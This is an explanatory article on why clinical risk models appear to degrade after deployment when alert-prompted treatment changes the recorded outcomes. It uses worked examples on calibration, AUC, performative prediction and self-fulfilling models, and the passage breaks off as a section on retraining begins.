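# Monitoring clinical risk models after deployment, when care prompted by their alerts changes the outcomes they predict

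## How acting on a prediction changes the record used to judge it

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that uses what a hospital already knows about a patient (age, diagnoses, pulse, blood results, current drugs) to estimate the probability of a future event, such as septic shock within hours or an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. Some models are simple enough to fit on an index card, while others run inside the electronic health record and recompute the risk whenever a new result arrives. Hospitals often set up an alert that messages a nurse or doctor when the risk passes a chosen threshold. The nurse or doctor may then examine the patient, order tests or start treatment. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced one such model, CHARTWatch, in October 2020 to predict deterioration on its medical wards. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon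 retraining after deployment*, Colacci (2025) uses CHARTWatch to examine what happens when a hospital retrains a model already in use.

Hospitals have to keep checking risk models after deployment because the models go out of date as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. The obvious check is to compare each prediction with what later happened to the patient. This kind of check works well for weather forecasts because they don't affect the weather. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with clinical risk models, which hospitals install so that staff will act on the predictions and change the outcomes. Suppose an alert warns of septic shock, a nurse starts fluids within the hour, and the shock never occurs. The hospital's database now holds a high prediction followed by no event, which is the same record a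 false alarm would leave.

### Scoring a model against what happened

The label is the recorded outcome, either event or no event. Analysts have several ways to score a model's predictions against these labels.

A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that 40% of patients with a predicted risk of 40% have the event. A crude summary of calibration is the observed-to-expected ratio (O:E), the number of events that occurred divided by the number the model predicted. A ratio below 1.0 means the model overestimates risk on average. Poor calibration leads to bad decisions. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) give the example of a clinic that offers a biopsy whenever the predicted risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%. If the clinic's model overestimates risk, many men will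 have unnecessary biopsies.

Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), also called the c-statistic. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the event was given a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every predicted risk in a well-calibrated model leaves the AUC unchanged, but the predictions are then about half the observed event rates.

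Once a threshold divides patients into flagged and unflagged, four simpler measures can be calculated. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the event, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it. Sensitivity is the share of events that occur in flagged patients. Specificity is the share of event-free patients who are unflagged.

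### A thousand patients

A hypothetical model flags 200 of 1,000 patients, each at 40% risk, and leaves the other 800 unflagged, each at 5%. The model is perfectly calibrated, so if nobody acts on the alerts, 80 flagged and 40 unflagged patients have the event. If every flagged patient instead receives a treatment that halves the risk, and none of them would have received it otherwise, the flagged group has 40 events instead of 80, while the unflagged group still has 40.

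| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Every flagged patient receives the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 200 flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Events among the 800 unflagged | 40 | 40 |
| All events | 120 | 80 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| NPV | 95% | 95% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% |
| Specificity | 86% | 83% |
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| O:E | 1.0 | 0.67 |

The AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one patient with the event and one without, that the model ranks correctly. Many pairs tie because the model gives only two scores, and each tie counts as half. Without treatment, 120 patients with the event and 880 without it make 105,600 pairs. The model ranks 60,800 of them correctly and ties on 40,000, so the AUC is (60,800 + 20,000) / 105,600, or about 77%. After treatment there are 73,600 pairs, of which the model ranks 30,400 correctly and ties on 36,800, so the AUC falls to about 66%.

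Forty people have avoided the event and the model's code is unchanged, yet nearly every measure has worsened, some of them badly. A quality team that saw only the right-hand column would have good reason to switch the model off.

The observed PPV falls further, making the model look worse, when the treatment is more effective or staff act on more of the alerts. If flagged patients' risk without the alert is r, a share a of them get the treatment because of the alert, and treatment cuts the risk by a proportion e, the observed PPV is r(1 − ae). With r at 40%, a at 1 and e at 0.5, the observed PPV is 20%. If staff respond to only half of the alerts, it is 30%.

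The formula also shows why the record alone cannot distinguish a working model from a broken one. At a hypothetical second hospital, staff ignore every alert, and a change to a laboratory assay has made the model overestimate risk, so the 200 patients it flags at 40% have a true risk of 20%. This hospital also records 40 events among the flagged patients and 40 among the unflagged, so every figure in the right-hand column is the same. The two hospitals' tables of predictions and labels could match row for row, even though the first hospital's model is working and preventing harm.

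Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, ran a similar exercise on a published model and real patient records. They edited the data as if clinicians had responded to the model. With a set probability, they added an intervention to the record of a flagged patient who lacked one, and with a second set probability, they then removed an adverse event in such a patient. As both probabilities approached 1.0, the AUC dropped substantially, although the predictions were unchanged. The exercise shows that the artefact is real, but not how large it is on an actual ward, because the researchers chose the two probabilities.

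The NPV is the only measure in the table that care prompted by alerts leaves unchanged. Ansari and colleagues prove that this holds generally, provided that the model affects care only through its alerts, so that unflagged patients get the care they would have had anyway. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, find that the observed NPV is biased upwards, but they are assessing how well the model predicts what would happen to patients under one fixed choice of treatment. If clinicians can see the predicted risk itself and also treat the more worrying patients below the threshold, the patients who remain untreated are healthier than the unflagged group as a whole, and the NPV among them is too high as a measure of the model's performance.

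### How a label changes

Label contamination is a change in the recorded outcome caused by care that the model's prediction prompted. Prevention, as in the worked example, is the most familiar form and the only desirable one. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that forecasts low blood pressure within six hours in ward patients with sepsis. If clinicians respond to a high predicted risk by giving fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds, the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

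An event can also go unrecorded because the patient's score was too low to prompt a test. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes this problem in screening for prostate cancer with the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood test. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA exceeds some threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about cancer in the men below it. The effect on measured accuracy can be large. Suppose that, among the thousand patients, doctors test all 200 who were flagged but only 80 of the 800 who were not, and analysts count only the patients who were tested. They will find 84 events, 80 of them in flagged patients, and report a sensitivity of 95% when the true figure is 67%. They will also report a specificity of 39% when the true figure is 86%, because the count leaves out most of the healthy unflagged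 patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the general rule that measured sensitivity is too high and measured specificity too low when only patients with a positive test go on to the definitive one.

An alert can also cause the opposite error by creating the label it is judged against. Many diagnoses in hospital databases partly record what staff did. Some definitions of sepsis, for example, count orders for blood cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders helps produce the diagnosis it predicted. Feng and colleagues list a similar problem with readmission as "circular definitions". When a patient comes to the emergency department, the hospital may be more likely to admit them if the model had earlier marked them as high risk. Labels created this way raise the apparent PPV whether or not the patients were any sicker.

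A prediction can lead staff to withdraw or withhold care, which then causes the predicted event. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, cite models that estimate the chance of death and inform decisions to stop life-saving treatment. If the patient then dies, the death confirms the prediction. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical case involving extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant. That patient and others like them are refused ECMO and die. When the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the predicted survival for such patients falls to 0%. The new data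 cannot reflect any improvement in ECMO since 2015 for these patients, because none of them received it.

If the alert raises the flagged group's risk from 40% to 60% in the same thousand patients, there are 160 events instead of 120, so the alerts have caused 40 more events. Yet the PPV rises from 40% to 60%, sensitivity from 67% to 75%, and the AUC from 0.77 to 0.83. Only the O:E ratio, at 1.33, suggests a problem, and it will return to 1 once someone recalibrates the model to predict 60% for the flagged group.

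One alert can have several of these effects at once. If early treatment prevents 40 events among the flagged patients, and extra testing finds 40 mild cases that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, the PPV stays at 40%. A steady accuracy figure therefore doesn't prove that the alert has left the labels unaffected.

### Three different risks

Statisticians define a clean label using potential outcomes, which are the outcomes a single patient would have in different versions of the same week that differ only in what the staff did. In one version, the alert appears and staff respond. In another, there is no alert and care runs its usual course. In a third, the patient does not get the treatment the alert is meant to prompt, whatever else happens. Each version ends with or without an event, and the hospital observes only one of them. These versions define three risks, which are easy to confuse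 because two of them are the same in many examples.

The observed risk is the frequency of the event recorded while the alert is running and clinicians are able to act on it. The usual-care risk is the probability of the event under ordinary care with no alert. The untreated risk is the probability of the event if the patient does not receive the specific treatment.

In the worked example, no flagged patient would have had the treatment without the alert, so the usual-care risk and the untreated risk were both 40%. In practice, some patients usually get the treatment already. Suppose doctors were giving it to a third of flagged patients before the alert was introduced, and that this third was no sicker than the rest. The untreated risk is then 48%, because a third of patients at 24% and two thirds at 48% average 40%. Once the alert leads doctors to treat everyone in the group, the observed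 risk is 24%. A model that predicts 40% is right about the risk under usual care, but its prediction is too low for untreated patients and far too high compared with the recorded outcomes.

Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, argue that a monitoring team should target the untreated risk, because a clinician deciding whether to treat wants to know what will happen without treatment. A model trained on past records instead predicts outcomes under whatever treatment similar patients used to get, so patients whom doctors have always treated promptly can appear to be at low risk. Ansari and colleagues target the usual-care risk, which is the risk of the outcome had the model not been in use. The hospital decided to deploy the model because of its accuracy under usual care, so they argue that its accuracy after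 deployment should be measured on the same basis.

Both positions are sound for their own purpose, but each has a drawback. If a new guideline doubles the use of the treatment, the usual-care risk falls, and a model can become wrong about it without any change in the disease. The untreated risk is steadier in that respect, but estimating it requires data on untreated patients, who may be few and unusual where the treatment is routine. The term "treatment-naive" is also used inconsistently. Sperrin and colleagues call a prediction "treatment-naïve" when it gives the risk without treatment, whereas Balcarcel and colleagues use "treatment-naive" for a model whose builders ignored treatment, which is close to the reverse.

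### Telling contamination from ordinary drift

Accuracy also declines for reasons unrelated to alerts. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) uses the general term dataset shift for change over time in clinical practice, patient populations and information systems. Fybish and Susnjak classify shifts by cause. An ageing population is an exogenous shift because it would have happened without the model. Endogenous shifts result from the model's use, and include label contamination and a fall in readmissions because high scores triggered follow-up visits.

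The effect of acting on alerts is distinct in principle from other changes in outcomes, but the two are hard to tell apart in the figures. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of models for acute kidney injury, developed on 2003 admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested on admissions up to 2012. The study used archived records, so no alerts had reached clinicians, yet the models increasingly overestimated risk as the incidence of the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, also increasingly overestimated risk across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, so the O:E ratio fell from about 0.73 to 0.37. This fall was steeper than the one in the worked example, and it happened during a decade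 when surgical and anaesthetic care improved.

In both of these cases the AUC held roughly steady, at around 0.75 for the kidney models and between 0.79 and 0.85 for EuroSCORE, whereas in the thousand patients it fell along with calibration. A falling AUC is not a reliable sign of contamination, because the AUC also falls when patients become more alike and there is less to rank them by. Contamination may also barely change the AUC if the alert's effects lower everyone's risk by the same proportion.

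Davis and colleagues tracked LACE+, a readmission model in live use at their own hospital, Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The monthly ratio of observed to expected (O:E) readmissions showed no trend for two and a half years, then a possible decline in the final year. They could not tell from the ratio alone whether better care was reducing readmissions or the model's calibration was worsening. Missing data could also have played a part, since the hospital may not see patients who return to a different one.

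The team's other model predicts suicidal behaviour, and changes in its performance were easier to interpret. The team tracked the number needed to screen, which is 1 divided by the PPV. In February 2021 the monthly median jumped from 19 to 136, equivalent to a fall in PPV from about 5% to under 1%. The hospital had begun to run the model on a much broader group of patients, and the team could check this explanation against the original group, where the number was still only 22. This kind of check doesn't work for contamination, because the alerts reach the same patients whose outcomes are used to judge the model.

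### One problem, many names

Researchers have described this problem several times, usually under a new name. The oldest work concerns diagnostic tests. In 1983 Begg and Greenes described verification bias, the distortion that arises when a test result decides who gets the definitive examination, and proposed a way to correct for it. Because a diagnostic test looks for a disease the patient already has, its result can affect whether the disease is detected but not whether it is present. A prediction can also prompt care that changes the outcome itself. The intuition that deploying a model for decision support is an intervention, and needs causal methods of evaluation, dates to at least the 1990s, according to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

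Paxton, Niculescu-Mizil and Saria (2013), in *Developing Predictive Models Using Electronic Medical Records*, warned of systematic biases in data that hospitals collect while treating people. Dyagilev and Saria (2015), in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions*, credit them with identifying "treatment-related censoring" and explain how it can harm patients. If doctors consistently treat a group of high-risk patients in time to prevent the event, a learning algorithm will give those patients' symptoms a low severity score. Staff elsewhere who rely on that score alone may then leave similar patients untreated. The doctors in this example act on their own judgement. A deployed model creates a more direct feedback loop, because its own output prompts the treatment that hides the risk.

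In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argued that the more effective a model and its interventions are, the faster the model will appear to degrade, and that refitting it may not be the best response. They proposed modeling the interventions together with the outcome. Sperrin and colleagues replied within weeks that this was on the right lines but insufficient, because adding treatment as another variable does not show what would have happened without it. They argued that explicit causal inference was necessary, and noted that obstetricians already called part of the problem the "treatment paradox".

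In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction, a formal framework for forecasts that influence what they forecast, and "performativity" has since become the general term. Medical papers had meanwhile settled on "confounding medical interventions". Feng and colleagues argue that a model's predictions do not, strictly speaking, confound the relation between treatment and outcome, so they replace "confounding" with "interfering". Ansari and colleagues still used the older phrase in 2026. Another term is "action-induced outcome bias". Colacci prefers "contamination bias" when a model changes the outcomes on which a hospital later retrains it.

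## What mathematical analysis shows about accuracy after deployment

People who build prediction models normally assume that future patients will resemble past ones, whatever the model predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their framework, the data depend on which model is deployed. D(θ) is the distribution of patients and outcomes that arises once the hospital uses a model with parameters θ, the numbers that fix its predictions.

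### Accuracy on data the model has shaped

The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here z is one patient's record, including the outcome, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, such as the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none). The "risk" in "performative risk" is expected error, not a risk to the patient's health. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it predicts at least as well as any other model on the data that result from its own use, so that retraining on those data gives the same model. A stable model is calibrated to the outcomes that follow when people act on its predictions, which may differ from the outcomes in the old records.

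A hypothetical example shows how stable and optimal predictions differ. A group of patients has a 40% risk under usual care, and a treatment halves that risk. Staff treat a share of the group equal to the predicted risk, so if the model predicts 40%, they treat 40% of the group, and 32% of the group has the event. The stable prediction is 33.3%, because staff then treat a third of the group and a third has the event. The optimal prediction under squared error is 35.7%, and 32.9% of the group then has the event. This prediction is slightly too high, but it leads staff to treat slightly more patients, which makes the event rarer and easier to predict. The two predictions are close in this example, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal.

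A hospital may not want a stable or an optimal model. In the same example, patients do best if the model predicts 100%, because staff then treat everyone and the risk falls to 20%, but 100% is the worst forecast the model could make. The retrained ECMO model predicted 0% survival for patients whom the hospital refused the machine. If those patients all die, the model's performative risk for that group is zero, so it is both stable and optimal.

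Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, distinguish forecasting, which aims to predict outcomes accurately, from steering, which aims to improve them. A model penalised only for prediction errors can score well however badly patients fare, and one penalised only for bad outcomes can score well even if its predictions are wrong. They illustrate the conflict with American school districts that use predictions to find pupils who are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, those pupils graduate and the correct predictions look wrong.

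The original framework allows deployment to change anything, including which patients arrive and their condition. Kim and Perdomo study a narrower case, outcome performativity, in which the prediction can change a patient's outcome but not the features used to make the prediction. In their model, a patient with features x who receives prediction ŷ has the event with a fixed probability p*(x, ŷ). The assumption that features don't change fits a single clinical alert well, because the patient's age and the morning's blood results are the same whether or not the alert fires, but it is less suitable for a model that recalculates risk every hour, since treatment after the first alert changes the next set of readings. The model also leaves out competition for staff time, where an alert about one patient draws a nurse away from another.

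### How the calibration curve bends

The previous section's formula for the observed PPV treated all flagged patients alike. Applied to each score separately, the same reasoning shows how miscalibrated a correct model will appear. Let s be the score, which for a correct model equals the usual-care risk, and let t(s) be the fraction of patients with that score whom staff treat because of the alert. Let r now be the treatment's risk ratio, the number by which it multiplies a patient's risk. Averaging over treated and untreated patients gives

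observed risk = t(s)·rs + (1 − t(s))·s = s[1 − t(s)(1 − r)].

In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) use the term "performative bias" for the change deployment causes in the observed risk of patients with given features. In this formula it is −s·t(s)(1 − r). It is zero where nobody acts on the alert, and it is further from zero at higher scores even if staff treat the same share of patients at every score.

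A calibration curve plots observed risk against predicted risk, and for a perfectly calibrated model it is a diagonal line. The table shows what happens to a correct model whose alert fires at a predicted risk of 20%, when the treatment halves the risk and staff respond more often to higher scores.

| Predicted risk | Share treated because of the alert | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5% |
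| 15% | 0 | 15% |
| 19% | 0 | 19% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% |
| 40% | 60% | 28% |
| 60% | 80% | 36% |
| 80% | 100% | 40% |

The curve follows the diagonal up to the threshold, drops there, and then rises much more slowly than the diagonal. Patients with a score of 19% have more events than patients with a score of 20%. If clinicians saw the score itself and responded to it gradually, with no fixed threshold, the curve would bend away from the diagonal without a break.

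The formula assumes that, among patients with the same score, those treated because of the alert have the same average risk as the others. This assumption often fails because clinicians at the bedside have information that isn't in the model's inputs. Suppose that half of the patients with a score of 40% have a risk of 60% and half have a risk of 20%, that treatment halves a patient's risk, and that staff treat half of the group. If staff choose patients at random, the observed risk is 30%, as the formula predicts. If they treat the sicker half, it is 25%, and if they treat the healthier half, perhaps because the others seem beyond help, it is 35%.

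The assumption also fails if some patients would have been treated without an alert, because the treatment has already lowered their usual-care risk. In the previous section's example, doctors already treated a third of the flagged patients, and the alert led them to treat the other two thirds. The formula gives an observed risk of 26.7%, but the correct figure is 24%, because the newly treated patients started from a higher risk. The formula is therefore a guide to the direction and rough size of the distortion. To correct a real calibration curve, an analyst would need to know more about who received the treatment.

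### Why outcomes alone cannot identify the cause

The calculation so far assumed that the model was correct, but a monitoring team has to work backward from the observed risk to judge whether it is. The previous section described two hospitals with identical records, one with a working model and the other with a broken model whose alerts staff ignored. Other explanations are also possible when a model flags 200 patients at 40% risk and 20% of them have the event. Each row of this table fits those figures exactly.

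| Usual-care risk of the flagged patients | Effect of acting on the alerts | Observed risk | Events prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Cuts risk by two thirds | 20% | 80 |
| 40% | Cuts risk by half | 20% | 40 |
| 30% | Cuts risk by a third | 20% | 20 |
| 20% | None | 20% | 0 |
| 10% | Doubles risk | 20% | 20 caused |

The 40% row describes the first of those hospitals and the 20% row describes the second, although a useless treatment would give the same figures as ignored alerts. The 30% row combines some decay with some benefit. In the 60% row, the model now underestimates risk and the alerts are helping more than anyone expected. In the 10% row, the alerts are harming patients. Depending on the row, the right response ranges from leaving the system alone to switching it off immediately, and the outcomes can't show which response is right. Even a million flagged patients would only make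 the 20% figure more precise. Every row would still fit, because the data determine only the product of the usual-care risk and the effect of acting on the alert.

Boeken and colleagues describe the same difficulty in causal terms, defining the deployment effect as the average outcome with the system in use minus the average outcome without it. Once the system is running, the hospital can measure the first average directly but not the second, because no patients are treated without the system. Boeken and colleagues show that neither the deployment effect nor the performative bias can be recovered unless the hospital randomises deployment or the analyst adds assumptions to the basic causal model. Kim and Perdomo's algorithm for learning how outcomes respond to predictions similarly needs data in which predictions or decisions were assigned at random.

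The event rate from before the hospital installed the model can stand in for the missing average only if nothing else has changed. The kidney-injury and EuroSCORE figures in the previous section show how far event rates can fall for other reasons. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports a modest drift of the same kind in a cardiovascular model, in line with a long decline in cardiovascular disease in UK primary care.

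Usual-care risk can also be higher than the model predicts, and then the alert's effect can hide the error. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical models degrade, gives the example of a model trained in a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, which may underpredict in a hospital where 20% do. Suppose such a model gives a score of 40% to patients whose usual-care risk is 60%, and acting on the alert cuts that risk by a third. Then 40% of them have the event, and the model looks perfectly calibrated even though it underestimates their usual-care risk by 20 percentage points. Anyone who relied on the score in a ward where staff were too busy to respond would expect 40% of these patients to have the event, when 60% would.

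The shape of the calibration curve gives more information than a single average. A sharp drop in observed risk at the 20% alert threshold is evidence that the alert itself is lowering the number of events, because a general fall in disease would be unlikely to begin at exactly that point. But the drop shows the effect only for patients near the threshold, and distinguishing an observed risk of 16% from 19% requires a great many of them. If clinicians respond gradually to the score, there will be no sharp drop. An alert that prompts extra tests can also raise the number of events recorded above the threshold and hide the benefit. Records of who received treatment can also help, if the analyst accepts the causal assumptions described in a later section.

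### When harm leaves discrimination intact

Some teams watch the AUC instead, reasoning that a model still ranks patients correctly even if treatment has lowered their risks. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) worked out what a change in AUC implies in a deliberately simple case. There is one treatment, one outcome and one yes-or-no feature that differs between patients, such as whether a tumour grows fast or slowly. Before deployment, doctors treat either everybody or nobody. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome exceeds a threshold, so treatment depends on the feature. The mix of patients stays the same.

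The researchers call a model harmful if one of the groups does worse after deployment than before, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises. Their main result is that a model can be both. Their example is palliative radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a medical centre that has been treating everyone decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Fast-growing tumours are more lethal, so the centre stops treating patients who have them. But these tumours also respond better to radiation, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping.

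The paper gives no figures for this example, so these are invented. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months whether or not they receive radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors, fast-growing | 40 | 20 |
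| All survivors | 100 | 80 |
| AUC for survival | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The policy has caused 20 deaths, and the model now ranks patients better than before. With only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and it rises whenever the gap in outcomes between the two groups widens. That gap has grown from 20 to 40 percentage points because the policy withdrew an effective treatment from the patients with the worse outlook.

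The example is hypothetical, and its claim that fast-growing tumours respond better rests on a 1966 study. But the practice it describes is real. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use partly to avoid aggressive treatment of patients who seem likely to die soon. Withholding it is sensible if it would be futile for those patients, but a good AUC afterwards is not evidence that it would have been.

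The model changes treatment for only one of the two groups, so someone who knows how doctors treated patients before deployment can tell from the direction of the change in AUC whether that group did better or worse.

| Whom doctors treat once the model is in use | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
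| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everybody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everybody | Harmful | Beneficial |

Most hospital alerts resemble the top row because they prompt a treatment that flagged patients would not otherwise have had. If the treatment works, the high-risk group's outcomes move closer to the low-risk group's, leaving a smaller difference for the model to detect. In the example of the thousand patients, this lowered the AUC from 0.77 to 0.66 as treatment prevented 40 events. If the treatment had cut risk by 90% instead of half, flagged patients would have had a lower event rate than unflagged ones (4% against 5%), and the AUC would have been 0.48, slightly worse than chance.

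Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that the AUC always falls if doctors treat high-risk patients with something that reduces the risk of everyone who receives it. It falls whether the model led doctors to start treating high-risk patients or to stop treating low-risk ones, so a drop can occur when patients are helped or when they are harmed. If doctors instead reserve a helpful treatment for low-risk patients, the AUC always rises, whether the model led them to add treatment or withdraw it. The proof doesn't depend on the model's accuracy before deployment, so a high AUC in the original validation study doesn't show whether the policy built on the model will help.

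To see whether harmful models have steady or rising AUCs only under extreme conditions, the researchers calculated results over a grid of settings. They varied the feature's odds ratio from 1.1 to 2.5 and the treatment's from 0.4 to 2.5, and let the treatment's effect differ between the two groups. They found such models at ordinary-looking settings, including ones where the treatment helped patients on average, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Because the researchers chose the grid, the results can't be used to estimate how often real models behave this way.

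The simple set-up also limits how hospitals can use the table. On a real ward, doctors were already treating some patients on their own judgement before the model arrived, but the table applies only if they treated all or none. Real models use many features, and staff follow some alerts and ignore others. A change in patient mix or a broken data feed can also lower the AUC, and someone using the table would take that drop as a sign of benefit for any alert in the top row. The researchers suggest using the table to look back at models deployed without proper evaluation, but advise against planning to rely on it for new ones. For those, they recommend a trial that randomises which caregivers have access to the model.

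### What steady calibration implies

A calibration check would have revealed the problem with the radiotherapy policy, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. But calibration also worsens when an alert prompts care that prevents the predicted outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on historical data and is still calibrated after doctors begin to use it, then for each group of patients either treatment has not changed or the treatment has no effect on the outcome.

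If a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, each group's predicted risk equals both its old risk and its new risk, so the group's risk has not changed. The change in a group's risk is the change in the share of its members who are treated, multiplied by the effect of the treatment. For this product to be zero, either the share treated must have stayed the same or the treatment must have no effect. The formula for the calibration curve gives the same result, since for s > 0, s[1 − t(s)(1 − r)] can equal s only if t(s) is 0 or r is 1.

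A model can stay calibrated after deployment and still be useful for treatment decisions. The researchers conclude that it cannot, which is right about the predicted outcome in their setting but too strong as a general statement about usefulness. Suppose the cancer centre had kept radiotherapy for fast-growing tumours and withdrawn it from slow-growing ones, where it does not affect survival. Survival would have stayed the same in every group and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated, but 100 people would have been spared the side effects. A model meant to cut unnecessary treatment, tests or days in hospital should leave the event rate unchanged.

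The theorem also depends on everyone who shares a score belonging to the same group, which is true when the model has a single yes-or-no feature. In a model with dozens of features, very different patients can share a score of 40%, and the alert might reduce the risk to 20% for half of them and raise it to 60% for the rest. The benefits and harms would cancel out, leaving the observed risk at 40% and the model calibrated at that score. The theorem also assumes that nothing else has changed, so it doesn't cover a model that underestimates a rising risk while effective care brings the observed rate back down to the prediction.

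Even with these qualifications, the theorem undermines a common way to judge an alert, which is to check that calibration remains good after deployment. If a hospital installs an alert to prevent the predicted event, calibration can normally remain good only if the alert fails to prevent that event.

### Counting the events an alert prevents

Hospitals most want to know how many events an alert prevents, and people often infer this from the accuracy figures. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) examines when that inference is valid. It considers the usual evaluation before deployment, in which analysts run a model on archived records from before any alert existed and count the true positives, the patients whom the model would have flagged and who went on to have the event.

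The number of true positives is the largest number of events the alert could have prevented, because the alert prompts no treatment for patients it does not flag, and treatment cannot prevent an event that was not going to happen. If the treatment multiplies every patient's risk by the same ratio r, the number prevented is (1 − r) times the number of true positives. In the thousand patients there were 80 true positives and r was 0.5, so the treatment prevented 40 events. Because the ratio is constant, models that trigger the same treatment can be compared fairly without knowing r. As long as r is below 1, a model with 100 true positives will prevent more events than one with 80.

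Nothing guarantees a constant ratio, and without one the comparison can fail completely. Schuler and colleagues imagine two models that each identify 100 of the 200 patients who will have an event, so both have a sensitivity of 50%. One mostly flags patients who are too ill to benefit from treatment, and the other flags patients who would respond. If treatment prevents half of the events in patients who respond and none in the others, treating the patients flagged by the second model prevents 50 events, while treating those flagged by the first prevents none. Boeken and colleagues describe a situation in which ranking patients by usual-care risk is the right basis for an alarm, because treatment is sure to bring the risk down to a known level and staff want to use it sparingly. The highest-risk patients then gain the most from treatment, whereas patients who are close to death often don't.

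After deployment, a true positive is a flagged patient who had the event either despite the alert or because of it. If treatment prevented every event among flagged patients, there would be no true positives. To work out how many events were prevented when true positives fall, a quality team would need to know the patients' risk under usual care, which the outcomes alone do not show.

Models that update their predictions during a hospital stay add another difficulty. Schuler and colleagues ran the Advanced Alert Monitor, an existing model that predicts deterioration every hour, over a large archive of hospital stays and counted its results in three ways that other researchers have used. Deterioration meant an unplanned transfer to intensive care or a death on the ward. With the alert threshold set at a 4% risk, they obtained these figures (the PPVs are calculated from the counts).

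| Method of counting | True positives | Alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour of every stay, with events in the next 12 hours | 28,879 | 406,987 | 7.1% |
| One score per patient, four hours after admission | 904 | 12,591 | 7.2% |
| Each patient's first alert, with any later event | 8,351 | 61,753 | 13.5% |

The number of true positives varies more than thirtyfold across the rows, although the model and the archive are the same in each. Counting every hour credits the model several times for a single event and includes hours that would have gone differently if staff had responded to an earlier alert. The count at four hours describes a system that the hospital switches on only for a moment. Schuler and colleagues recommend counting first alerts, because the record up to that point matches what would have happened with the system running. The resulting 8,351 true positives are an estimate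 of the most events the alerts could have prevented if staff ignored any later alert for the same patient.

The true number may be far lower, because an alert can be correct and still come too late. A simulation by the same researchers represented patients as points drifting along a line towards a boundary, and treatment as a push in the opposite direction. With the alert threshold set at a predicted risk of 40%, events followed 348 of 435 first alerts in the untreated data, a PPV of 80%. In a simulated trial of the same alert, treatment prevented only 74 events, because many points were already moving too fast to stop. Lowering the threshold to 20% gave 702 true positives and 606 prevented events. The exact counts deserve little weight, because the paper describes a test set of 500 patients but reports 908 first alerts from it. The mechanism is still familiar from medicine, where deterioration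 is easiest to predict once it is well under way.

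## What simulations show about retraining on altered outcomes

When a model's predictions no longer match recorded outcomes, the usual fix is to retrain it on more recent records. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that many people who call for closer monitoring of medical AI consider such updating the best approach. It often is the best approach for ordinary drift. For example, by 2011 EuroSCORE was predicting more than twice as many deaths as occurred, and refitting it to recent operations would have corrected its predictions.

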